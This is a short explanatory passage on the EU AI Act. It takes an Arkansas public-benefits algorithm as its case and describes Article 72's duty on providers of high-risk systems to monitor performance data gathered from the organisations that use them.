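A system like the one in Arkansas would fit the EU rules better, because decisions about public benefits are on the high-risk list. A reporting duty alone might not have helped, though, since the vendor didn't know about the errors until the lawsuit. Article 72 of the Act covers the stage before errors are known. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from the organisations that use them. A provider with 100 customers could use this data to look for a small shift that none of them can detect alone.
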